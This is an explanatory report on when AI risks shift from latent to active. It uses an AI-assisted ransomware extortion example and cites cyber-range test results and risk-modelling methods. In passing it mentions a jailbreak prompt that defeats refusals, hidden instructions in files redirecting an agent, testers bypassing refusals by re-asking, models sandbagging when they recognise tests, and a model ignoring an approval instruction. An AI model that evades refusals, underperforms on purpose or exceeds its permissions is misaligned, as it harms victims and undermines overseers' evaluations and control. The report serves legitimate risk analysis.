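# When does an AI risk become active? Capability, deployment, barriers and incentives

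## What it means for an AI risk to be latent or active

An AI risk is a possible harm that someone could cause by using an AI system, or that the system could cause unprompted. The risk is *latent* when something the harm needs is still missing. For example, the system that could cause it may run on a closed machine, an obstacle may still prevent it, or nobody may have a reason to cause it. The risk is *active* when everything the harm needs is in place, so that it could happen now, even if it hasn't yet.

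One way to tell a latent risk from an active one is to check four conditions: what the system can do, where it runs, what stands in the way, and who would gain. No standard theory explains how risks become active, so anyone using these conditions has to borrow from neighbouring fields such as intelligence analysis, safety engineering and cyber-loss modelling, and from AI developers' safety policies.

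### An example: extortion of a company

Criminal groups extort companies with ransomware, which is software that encrypts files so that only the holder of a key can read them. A group breaks into a company's network, finds the machines that hold the orders and the payroll, copies the files, runs the ransomware, and demands money. Suppose that an AI model does the skilled part of this work.

Suppose a developer trains a model that can find weak points in a network and write code to exploit them. In a closed test, it breaks into a replica of a mid-sized manufacturer's network in an afternoon. Only forty of the developer's employees can use the model, on machines with no internet connection. A criminal group would pay well to use it for extortion but cannot get access to it. The risk is latent because people can describe how the extortion would work, but it cannot happen under these conditions.

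Six months later the developer starts to sell access to the model, which now runs inside a program that can execute commands on the customer's computer. The developer has trained the model to refuse criminal work, and for some weeks it does, so the risk stays latent because one condition is missing. Then a prompt that gets around the refusals circulates on a forum. Meanwhile, the manufacturer has put off updating the server its staff use to log in from home. The criminal group opens an account. The risk is now active, even though nothing has happened to the manufacturer yet and its managers have no reason to think that anything has changed.

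Three weeks after that, the group breaks in. Production stops for nine days and the company pays. The harm is realised.

The dates in this story apply to one manufacturer. A competitor updated its server in time, so the same model and the same criminals pose only a latent risk to that company. "AI-enabled extortion is an active risk" is therefore shorthand for saying that the conditions hold for a particular system, attacker and set of victims, which a careful speaker can name.

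### Hazard, pathway, risk and baseline

A *hazard* is a property or condition that can give rise to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks cyber offence into a hazard (a model with offensive cyber capabilities), an event (someone carries out an attack) and consequences such as compromised infrastructure or disrupted supply chains. Chin classifies the capability as a hazard because it is dual-use. Attackers and a company's own security staff can both use it to find the same vulnerabilities, so it may or may not lead to harm.

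Chin admits that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. In the example, one could just as well call the neglected server the hazard. An advantage of using the word for the capability instead is that large developers already test capabilities. Chin also lists hazards unrelated to a model's abilities, such as energy-intensive data centres, which can harm the environment gradually without a single triggering event.

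A *pathway* is the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a particular harm. In the example, the pathway starts with the model's skill, continues through the paid account, the trick that defeats the refusals and the old server, and ends with nine days of lost production. One hazard usually has many pathways. The same skill could be used to steal the manufacturer's designs or to shut down a hospital, and each of those harms would require its own conditions.

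*Risk*, in the general definition that Chin adopts, is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which analysts usually express through sources, possible events, their consequences and their likelihood. For present purposes a risk is the possibility that a hazard leads to harm along some pathway. A dangerous capability on its own is a hazard and not yet a risk; it takes a pathway, even one with gaps, to make it one. The remaining definitions follow:

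- A *latent risk* is a risk whose pathway someone can describe but which lacks at least one condition that the pathway needs.
- An *active risk* is a risk for which every condition that its pathway needs now holds, whether or not anyone has observed harm.
- *Realised harm* is harm that has already occurred through the pathway.

Security analysts often talk about threats and threat modelling instead of the risks and pathways in these definitions. Chin avoids "threat modelling" because the phrase implies a threat actor, and some AI harms, such as accidents, have no clear one.

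The definitions also concern systems more than models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, where a system includes the tools, interface and software around the model. In the example, the model hardly changed between the laboratory and the day of the attack, but the system gained customers and the power to execute commands.

The *baseline* is the harm, or the chance of success, that would exist without the AI system. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, describes ransomware as a danger that grew because criminals became more capable as attack tools and markets for exploits spread, while many critical systems stayed poorly protected. None of this required AI. The group in the example might have entered the manufacturer's network anyway, with rented tools, in five weeks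 instead of three. If so, most of the realised harm belongs to the baseline, and the model only let the group get in two weeks sooner.

### Three meanings of "active"

People who disagree over whether an AI risk has become active may be using the word "active" differently. It can mean that harm is now possible, that expected harm (losses weighted by their probability) exceeds the baseline by more than a stated limit, or that someone has observed misuse or harm.

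The extortion case shows how far these meanings can diverge. On the day the criminal group opens its account, harm is possible but nobody has observed any. Suppose the model raises the manufacturer's yearly chance of a successful attack from 2 to 3 per cent, and such an attack costs $1 million on average. AI then adds $10,000 a year to the company's expected loss. If a regulator or an insurer has set the limit at $50,000 per company, the risk is still within the limit.

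A latent risk can also exceed a limit on expected harm. Suppose that while the model was still in the laboratory, thieves had a 1 in 50 chance of copying it within the year, and that a stolen copy would cost companies $5 billion. The expected harm for that year would be $100 million, which may well exceed a limit, even though nobody outside the laboratory could use the model yet. Expected harm includes the chance that a missing condition will be met before the period ends, whereas whether a risk is active depends only on whether harm is possible now. A developer might therefore have good reason to guard a latent risk more closely than an active one.

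Incident records are a poor guide to whether a risk is latent or active. The group might have used the model only to improve the English in its ransom note, after breaking in with old tools. Investigators would be right to record this as a misuse of AI, but the manufacturer would have lost the same nine days without the model. The group might also have tried the model on the network and failed, which is misuse without harm. Even a record of harm describes only the past. If the developer then blocks the wording the group used and the manufacturer updates its server, this particular pathway is latent again. The absence of a record is also weak evidence that a risk is latent, because a company that pays the ransom quietly leaves no report, and the traces in its network may not show whether a person or a model wrote the attack code.

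These meanings call for different kinds of work. Jackson and colleagues divide risk modelling into two jobs: mapping the causal pathways from hazard to harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of that harm. Mapping the pathways well and checking them against the facts is enough to show that harm is possible, but showing that harm exceeds a limit requires an estimate, and the methods for producing one are immature. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

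For extortion, the nearest existing tool is probably Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a framework for quantifying cyber losses. An analyst splits the risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much each loss costs, estimates a range for each factor, and combines the ranges by simulation. Jackson and colleagues call FAIR the most mature attempt of its kind but point out that it suits human attackers with fairly stable habits. It also lacks the causal structure to trace which AI capability made which attack possible. An analyst could use it to estimate the manufacturer's total expected loss but would still have trouble separating the AI system's share from the baseline, as a limit on added harm requires.

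Below, "active" means that harm is now possible, unless the text states another meaning. Whether a risk is active depends on the present state of the world, not on where somebody has drawn a limit or whether anybody was watching. A drawback of this definition is that it includes small risks, since harm only has to be possible.

### The four conditions and their older relatives

The pathway from an AI system to a harm may need up to four conditions.

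- Capability: the system can carry out the tasks that the pathway requires of it.
- Deployment: the system runs where it can do those tasks, within reach of whoever would use it and with the resources and permissions that the tasks need.
- Barriers: the technical, material, legal and social obstacles along the pathway no longer stop it.
- Incentives: some actor stands to gain enough from the harmful act, or from an act that leads to harm, to go through with it.

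The list appears in this four-part form in a table on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. The table has a one-line description and an example for each condition, but gives no reason to think that all four are necessary or that together they are sufficient. The list therefore has to be judged by how well it sorts actual pathways and by what it adds to several older schemes that cover much of the same ground.

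In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published the quasi-formula "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent" in an article on disarmament in the Cold War. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a common adage of defence analysts, that threat equals capability times intent, to this article. If either factor falls to zero, so does the perceived threat, so a state could feel safe once its rival lost either its weapons or the wish to use them. Singer proposed to put the weapons in the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent instead. Her claim that this reduced the threat to zero is a little too simple. Most of the warheads stayed where they were, so the threat had become latent, in the vocabulary used here, and could return as quickly as intentions changed.

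Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking threat*, found that intelligence agencies had assessed threats by capability and intent long before Singer wrote the formula down, and continued to do so for five decades with little criticism. He tested the model on three mass-casualty attacks: New York and Washington in 2001, Bali in 2002 and London in 2005. He concluded that the model, which agencies had used against clearly defined states, is too simple for loose, ill-defined groups. The same objection applies to AI misuse, where the likely actor is often a small group or a single person unknown to any agency.

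Singer's formula also leaves out obstacles and access. Leaving out access mattered little in the Cold War, because a state that owned missiles could use them. But an AI model usually belongs to its developer, while the person who would misuse it is a customer or a thief. Because the capability may never reach that person, deployment is a separate condition among the four.

The means, motive and opportunity that criminal investigators look for are a closer match. Means corresponds to capability and motive to incentive, while opportunity covers both access to the victim and the lack of anything to prevent the crime. The trio is a rule of thumb for finding and convicting suspects, and courts in common-law countries do not generally require proof of motive. Investigators start from a harm that has already occurred and ask who could have done it, so they don't need to distinguish between a tool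 that nobody could get and a lock that nobody could open. Someone trying to prevent a harm does need to, because the developer controls access to the model and the manufacturer controls its own server.

American security agencies commonly use a third scheme, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, applies it to AI. Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that create pathways to harm. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technical systems and institutions that let the threat through, and consequence covers the resulting harm. The federation gives polio as an example. Vaccination reduced vulnerability and the effective threat so much that overall risk fell dramatically, although the virus survived. The federation adds that the equation is a heuristic and should not be taken literally. For instance, attackers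 adapt to defences, so the factors do not vary independently.

| Condition | Singer (1958) | Criminal investigation | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Estimated capability | Means | Threat (capability) |
| Deployment | No separate term | Opportunity (access) | No separate term; partly threat, partly vulnerability |
| Barriers | No term | Opportunity (nothing in the way) | Vulnerability, as the absence of barriers |
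| Incentives | Estimated intent | Motive | Threat (intent) |
| No counterpart | – | – | Consequence |

Some of these matches are only approximate. In the older schemes, capability means what the hostile actor can do with all his tools, whereas in the four conditions it means what the AI system can do. An experienced extortion gang has plenty of capability in Singer's sense before it opens an account with an AI developer, and that existing capability is part of the baseline. Intent also differs from incentive, since the gang has an incentive to extort any company that can pay but intends to extort only the few it has picked. Incentives are usually easier for outsiders to establish, but they are less useful for predicting who will be attacked and when.

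The four conditions help determine whether the manufacturer can lose its files, but not how serious the loss would be. An analyst needs a separate estimate to learn whether it would set the company back nine days or put it out of business.

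## Capability: when a system can do what the harm requires

The capability condition holds when an AI system can carry out steps on the pathway that the actor could not otherwise do, or could not do at the same speed or scale. The extortion gang needs to find a weak point in the manufacturer's network and write code to exploit it. If nobody in the gang can do this and the model can, the condition holds. It also holds if one member can do the work in three weeks and the model can do it in an afternoon, because the gang can then attack many companies in the time one used to take.

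*Uplift* is what an AI system adds to an actor's speed, scale or chance of success over the baseline. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability uplift, where a model gives attackers skills they lacked, from throughput uplift, where it makes them faster or lets them attack more targets. They judged in early 2025 that AI mainly made attackers faster.

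### Absolute and relative standards

An absolute standard is a fixed level of performance that doesn't depend on who uses the model. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability is an example. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a model at this level as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A relative standard measures what the model adds for a particular actor who already has other tools, so an analyst must specify the actor first. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. The adversary has general scientific literacy and paid access to a model, but no expertise in the field and no laboratory.

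The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that open language models can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and that anyone can find the same information on the internet. A test of such a model's knowledge would find a dangerous capability, even though the model adds little to what a search engine provides.

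Kapoor and colleagues call the added part *marginal risk*. They asked how much open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology. In their six-step method, an analyst names the threat and the likely actors, describes the risk that exists without the model, describes existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

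Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for this, so they rated the marginal risk as low. They found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop could produce these before generative AI, but a person with no skill in image editing can use an open model that someone has adapted to depict a specific victim, and people had already made vast numbers of such images.

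They based their rating for vulnerabilities on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The 2026 test results described below make that much harder to assume.

Another difficulty with relative standards is that the answer depends on the baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open model as adding minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. Suppose five models come out in succession, each raising a gang's success rate by a fifth over the previous model. Each release looks minor against that baseline, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.5.

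Setting the baseline at what the actor could do without AI avoids this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first estimate the risk from actors who make little or no use of AI, then estimate the uplift separately. Comparing a model with other available models is still the right way to decide whether withholding it would prevent anything.

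The same model can meet the condition for a novice and fail to meet it for an expert. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, cites a study of viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Non-experts who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. If one in ten could do it with the internet alone, that would mean about one in three with the model. A virologist who can already write such a protocol gains far less. (Writing a protocol is also a long way from producing a virus.)

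In another case that CSIS describes, researchers used models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable ones. The models gave a skilled team with a laboratory a new capability, but a novice could not have used the output.

Developers still mostly use absolute thresholds, for practical reasons. An absolute test needs only a model and a task, while a relative test also needs comparable groups of people working with and without the model. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely tied to a particular threat, and clear enough that experts agree on whether a model has crossed them. An evaluator can derive such a threshold from an unacceptable level of risk or from what attackers can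 already do. A threshold set just above attackers' current abilities is implicitly relative, so it goes out of date as their other tools improve.

### Finding the steps that hold attackers back

A model can be good at many parts of an attack without making the attack much easier. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use *bottleneck analysis* to find the parts that matter. It goes roughly as follows:

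1. Choose representative attacks. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, among them phishing, malware and denial of service.
2. Divide each attack into phases. The usual ones are reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and finally the theft or damage itself.
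3. Estimate what each phase costs an attacker without AI.
4. Mark as a bottleneck every phase that takes at least 10 per cent of the total resources.
5. Test the model on tasks from those phases and ask how far it cheapens them, in time, in the skill the attacker needs, in the rate of success and in the number of targets.

To estimate costs, ten of Google's offensive security experts considered thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase, and the team converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000 a year. Weaponisation took 36 per cent of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks. Reconnaissance took 19 per cent and was a bottleneck in seven, while installation took 3 per cent.

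These shares limit how much a model can reduce the cost of an attack. If a phase accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and the model divides the cost of that phase by *k*, the cost of the whole attack falls to 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of the original. A model that makes weaponisation ten times cheaper brings the cost of the average attack down to 68 per cent. The same reduction for installation brings it down only to 97 per cent, and even free installation would save the attacker little.

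The team tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now old. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands on each. Its success rate was 40 per cent on operational security (avoiding detection and adapting to defences), 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues link operational security mainly to installation and to command and control, which together took less than a tenth of the attackers' resources. The model therefore did best at a skill used mainly in stages that take few resources, and they judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

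The 10 per cent line is a convention. A more serious problem is that the costs are those of a Google expert. A step that takes the expert one day is assigned a low cost, but a gang without an expert may be unable to do it. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the probability that the actor succeeds at each step, partly because they think this measure carries over better to other kinds of risk. By that measure, a step at which the gang has a 5 per cent chance of success is a bottleneck, even if its cost is low.

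Bottlenecks also depend on the actor's position. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a software developer who attacks the infrastructure operator that employs him. He knows the target and probably acts from inside its network, so a model's skill at researching targets from outside would help him little. He would need help moving from one machine to another without being detected.

### How often the system has to succeed

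METR, a research non-profit, rates AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR reports the horizon at 50 and 80 per cent probability. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, by a wide margin.

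To see why, suppose that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The odds are even at the 50 per cent horizon, 2 to 1 for tasks half as long, and 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, for tasks a quarter as long. A system with a four-hour horizon at 50 per cent would then have a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent. METR's 2025 figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in about the same ratio, at roughly an hour for 50 per cent and roughly a quarter of an hour for 80 per cent.

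How reliable a model must be to cause harm depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker who can keep trying with little effort and without being noticed needs only one success. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent after ten attempts and 90 per cent after 22. Attempts are rarely independent in practice, because a model that gets stuck on one kind of step is likely to get stuck there again, so the real chance is usually lower.

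A 50% success rate is enough for a gang attacking several hundred poorly defended companies, since it hardly cares which ones it breaks into. A gang with one valuable target needs better odds, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the gang lose the access it had.

Reliability also matters more when tasks depend on one another. A system with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of five tasks in a row will complete all five only about a third of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of completing 32 steps, it would need a 99.3 per cent chance of success at each step, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

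### The UK's simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step attack in a simulation called The Last Ones. The simulation is a *cyber range*, a mock network for practising attacks, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without any passwords and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

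In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better in May. By August, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had finished once, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart.

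| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | Spring | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July to August | 1 of 10 | 17 |
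| Most capable closed models | July to August | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May could therefore be partly due to luck, though the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before.

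Even Kimi K3's single success matters, because attempts are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run on the range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, another open model. If Kimi K3's runs cost about as much as GLM-5.2's, 22 runs would cost roughly $1,000 and give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

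But The Last Ones is an easy target. Nobody defends the network, it has no defensive software, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. AISI concluded from the first complete attack that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but that it was uncertain how the model would do against well-defended ones.

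AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route, and it took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It had posted the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so a high score on the easy range was a poor guide to performance on the hard one.

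Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research divisions, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The models started with network access but no credentials, and they had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's chief administrator account. AISI gave them only this objective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

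Several features made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A standard Windows protection for credentials was also off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and a faulty router setting let the models impersonate machines inside the network. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

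The lack of defenders is probably the most important gap, because a range without them barely tests a model's ability to stay unnoticed. In September the testing company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved all of the company's network attack tasks, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. These results suggest that the ability to break in had improved faster than the ability to stay unnoticed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but this need not conflict with the later AISI result, since the targets were different.

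All these results measure the models' absolute capability. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which depends on what the attacker can already do. GPT-6.2 Astra would mainly save money and time for an intelligence service whose own staff could break into a network like Zero Energy, but it would give a criminal gang without such staff a new ability.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

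In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. More attempts narrow this range, but only for the conditions tested, and an attacker can choose conditions in which the model is more likely to succeed.

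For instance, a tester has to decide how many tokens (fragments of words) a model may process in each attempt. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of AISI's six longest tasks. Once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. Better prompts and better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work, can have similar effects. AISI used a simple scaffold in those tests and acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as describing even the successful Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

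Refusals can also look like inability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) to remove its refusals or teach it a skill it lacked when the developer tested it.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, it would have to recognise when it is being tested, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that advanced models increasingly can. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show. None of the results above shows that a model deliberately failed a test, but a tester who sees only a low score cannot easily rule out sandbagging.

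Successes are stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. Gekker and colleagues note that a model may solve a task from memory if its training data included the solution. In Zero Energy, the faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The usual answer to unreliable negative results is a safety margin. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the dangerous level and somewhat below it, so that evaluators can see a model approaching and the developer can act at the lower level. The size of the margin depends on how fast models improve between tests and how much ability the tests miss. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it grows about 2.4 times in six months. If a developer tests twice a year, regards eight-hour tasks as dangerous, and thinks a determined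 attacker could get the model to complete tasks twice as long as its own testers can, the developer should act when the model completes tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes in testing.

A margin of this kind is reliable only if the trend behind it holds, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the February trend. But wider margins would lead a developer to restrict some models that turn out to be harmless. Gekker and colleagues add that people may stop trusting tests that are too strict, and then ignore them when a real danger appears.

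### Whether capability is necessary at all

Incompetent systems also do harm. If a hospital relies on a chatbot to calculate doses and the chatbot gets them wrong, patients suffer because the system cannot do what its users think it can. A capability threshold would miss this risk. Capability is therefore a necessary condition only where the harm depends on the system doing something difficult, as in the extortion case. Where the harm comes from misplaced trust, the system only has to be convincing enough for people to rely on it.

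## Deployment: what the system can reach, and who can use it

A model that can break into company networks poses no immediate danger to the manufacturer if nobody who would attack the manufacturer can use the model and the model cannot reach the manufacturer's network by itself. The deployment condition therefore depends on both who can use the system and what the system can reach.

A system's reach and the range of people who can use it can differ widely. A gang might have an account with a chatbot that only writes text, so someone has to copy every command into a terminal and paste the result back. An *agent* is a model inside a program that lets it act over many steps, and a developer's engineers might run one that controls a hundred machines but has no outside users. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can do severe harm with a system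 that has little autonomy. Access therefore usually matters more than reach for misuse, while reach matters more for harm that a system causes unprompted.

### What the system can reach

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a system's surroundings with three terms:

- *Deployment context* is the job a system does together with the place where it does it, such as processing information at an intelligence agency.
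- *Affordances* are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or the means to run code.
- *Permissions* are the actions that a system has authority to take with those resources.

Stix and colleagues chose these terms to address loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Researchers don't agree on which abilities or tendencies would lead to that, or at what level they would become dangerous. But a company can find out today which accounts and tools it has given a system, so Stix and colleagues recommend starting there.

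The task a system performs matters as much as where it is deployed. A system that transliterates old documents in a military archive works in the same environment as one that helps select targets, but a malfunction in the archive system would harm few people. A system also needs both affordances and permissions to act. It cannot publish posts on a social media site if it has access to the site but permission only to read, or if it has permission to publish but no connection to the site.

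Suppose the manufacturer in the extortion example uses the same model for three jobs:

| Job | Affordances | Permissions | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering employees' questions about software | A chat window and a folder of manuals | Read the manuals and write answers | An employee follows bad advice |
| Handling email from suppliers | A mailbox and the order system | Read and draft messages, and send them once an employee approves | A supplier's price list goes to a competitor |
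| Installing updates on office and factory machines | An administrator account on every machine | Run any command without asking | Production stops |

The model would get the same score on a hacking test in all three jobs. On the help desk, it can only write text in a chat window, so it can't use its skill at moving between machines. In the maintenance job, it has an administrator account that lets it use that skill. If it misreads an instruction there, or an attacker hides instructions in a file it reads, it could stop the factory before anyone notices.

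Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably cause severe harm and the system's complexity, or a lack of time to respond, would let the failure spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar division, but treats the importance of the connected systems as a separate factor called criticality. Criticality mostly affects how serious the harm would be. Affordances and permissions have more effect on whether the harm can happen at all, so they matter most for telling a latent risk from an active one.

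A permission limits what a system can do only if something enforces it. The manufacturer could set up its mail server to hold every message until an employee approves it, or it could just instruct the model to ask before sending. Both arrangements deny the model permission to send email by itself, but under the second one it still can. An analyst assessing whether harm is possible should count everything the system could do if it ignored its instructions, and then separately estimate how likely it is to ignore them.

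For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the job needs it, listing everything the system could do with it, and permitting only what the job requires. Permission to run any code needs particular care because it lets the system act without its supervisor's knowledge.

But limits make a system less useful. An email assistant saves less time if it has to wait for approval, so the manufacturer will be tempted to drop the approval step after a few months without trouble. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as systems improve, and think advanced systems might also persuade people to give them more access.

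Their approach works less well against misuse, because the person misusing a system can supply the affordances. The extortion gang would connect the model to its own computers, email accounts and list of targets. The developer can refuse to provide tools, but it can't stop a customer from building them. To prevent the gang from attacking anyone with the model, the developer has to control who can use it.

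### Who can use the system

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to vetted customers, open it to the public, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Public access is usually through a website or an *application programming interface* (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to estimate how much this choice matters for cyberattacks. They set the harm that AI adds under public access at 1 and give each other form of release a multiplier, which they call the exposure scalar:

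harm under a form of release = *s* × harm under public access

For each kind of attacker, they break the multiplier down into five parts:

*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *D* + *L*

*A* is the attackers' access to the model, *C* is how much of its capability they can use despite the safeguards, *T* is how much work they can get out of it, *D* is how often their misuse escapes detection, and *L* is leakage, for example through theft of the model.

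Suppose 1 per cent of low-skill attackers get through a developer's vetting, filters halve the useful ability they can get from the model, usage limits hold them to half the volume they want, and monitoring misses 40 per cent of what they do. If nothing leaks, *s* is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.001. Anterola and colleagues use the same value for low-skill attackers under vetted access.

They distinguish five levels of attacker, and the table below gives the multipliers for three of them. The last column is their central estimate of the yearly harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add across all five levels.

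| Form of release | Low-skill attackers | Groups that attack large companies | State-level attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |

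These figures are far less precise than they look. Anterola and colleagues call the multipliers "uncited author priors", meaning they chose the values rather than measuring them. The dollar amounts also depend on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The model leaves out whatever defenders would gain from using the same AI.

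Anterola and colleagues assert with confidence only that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, because this holds across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. They took the $1 billion threshold from a California law on catastrophic AI risks, although the law applies it to damage from a single incident. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

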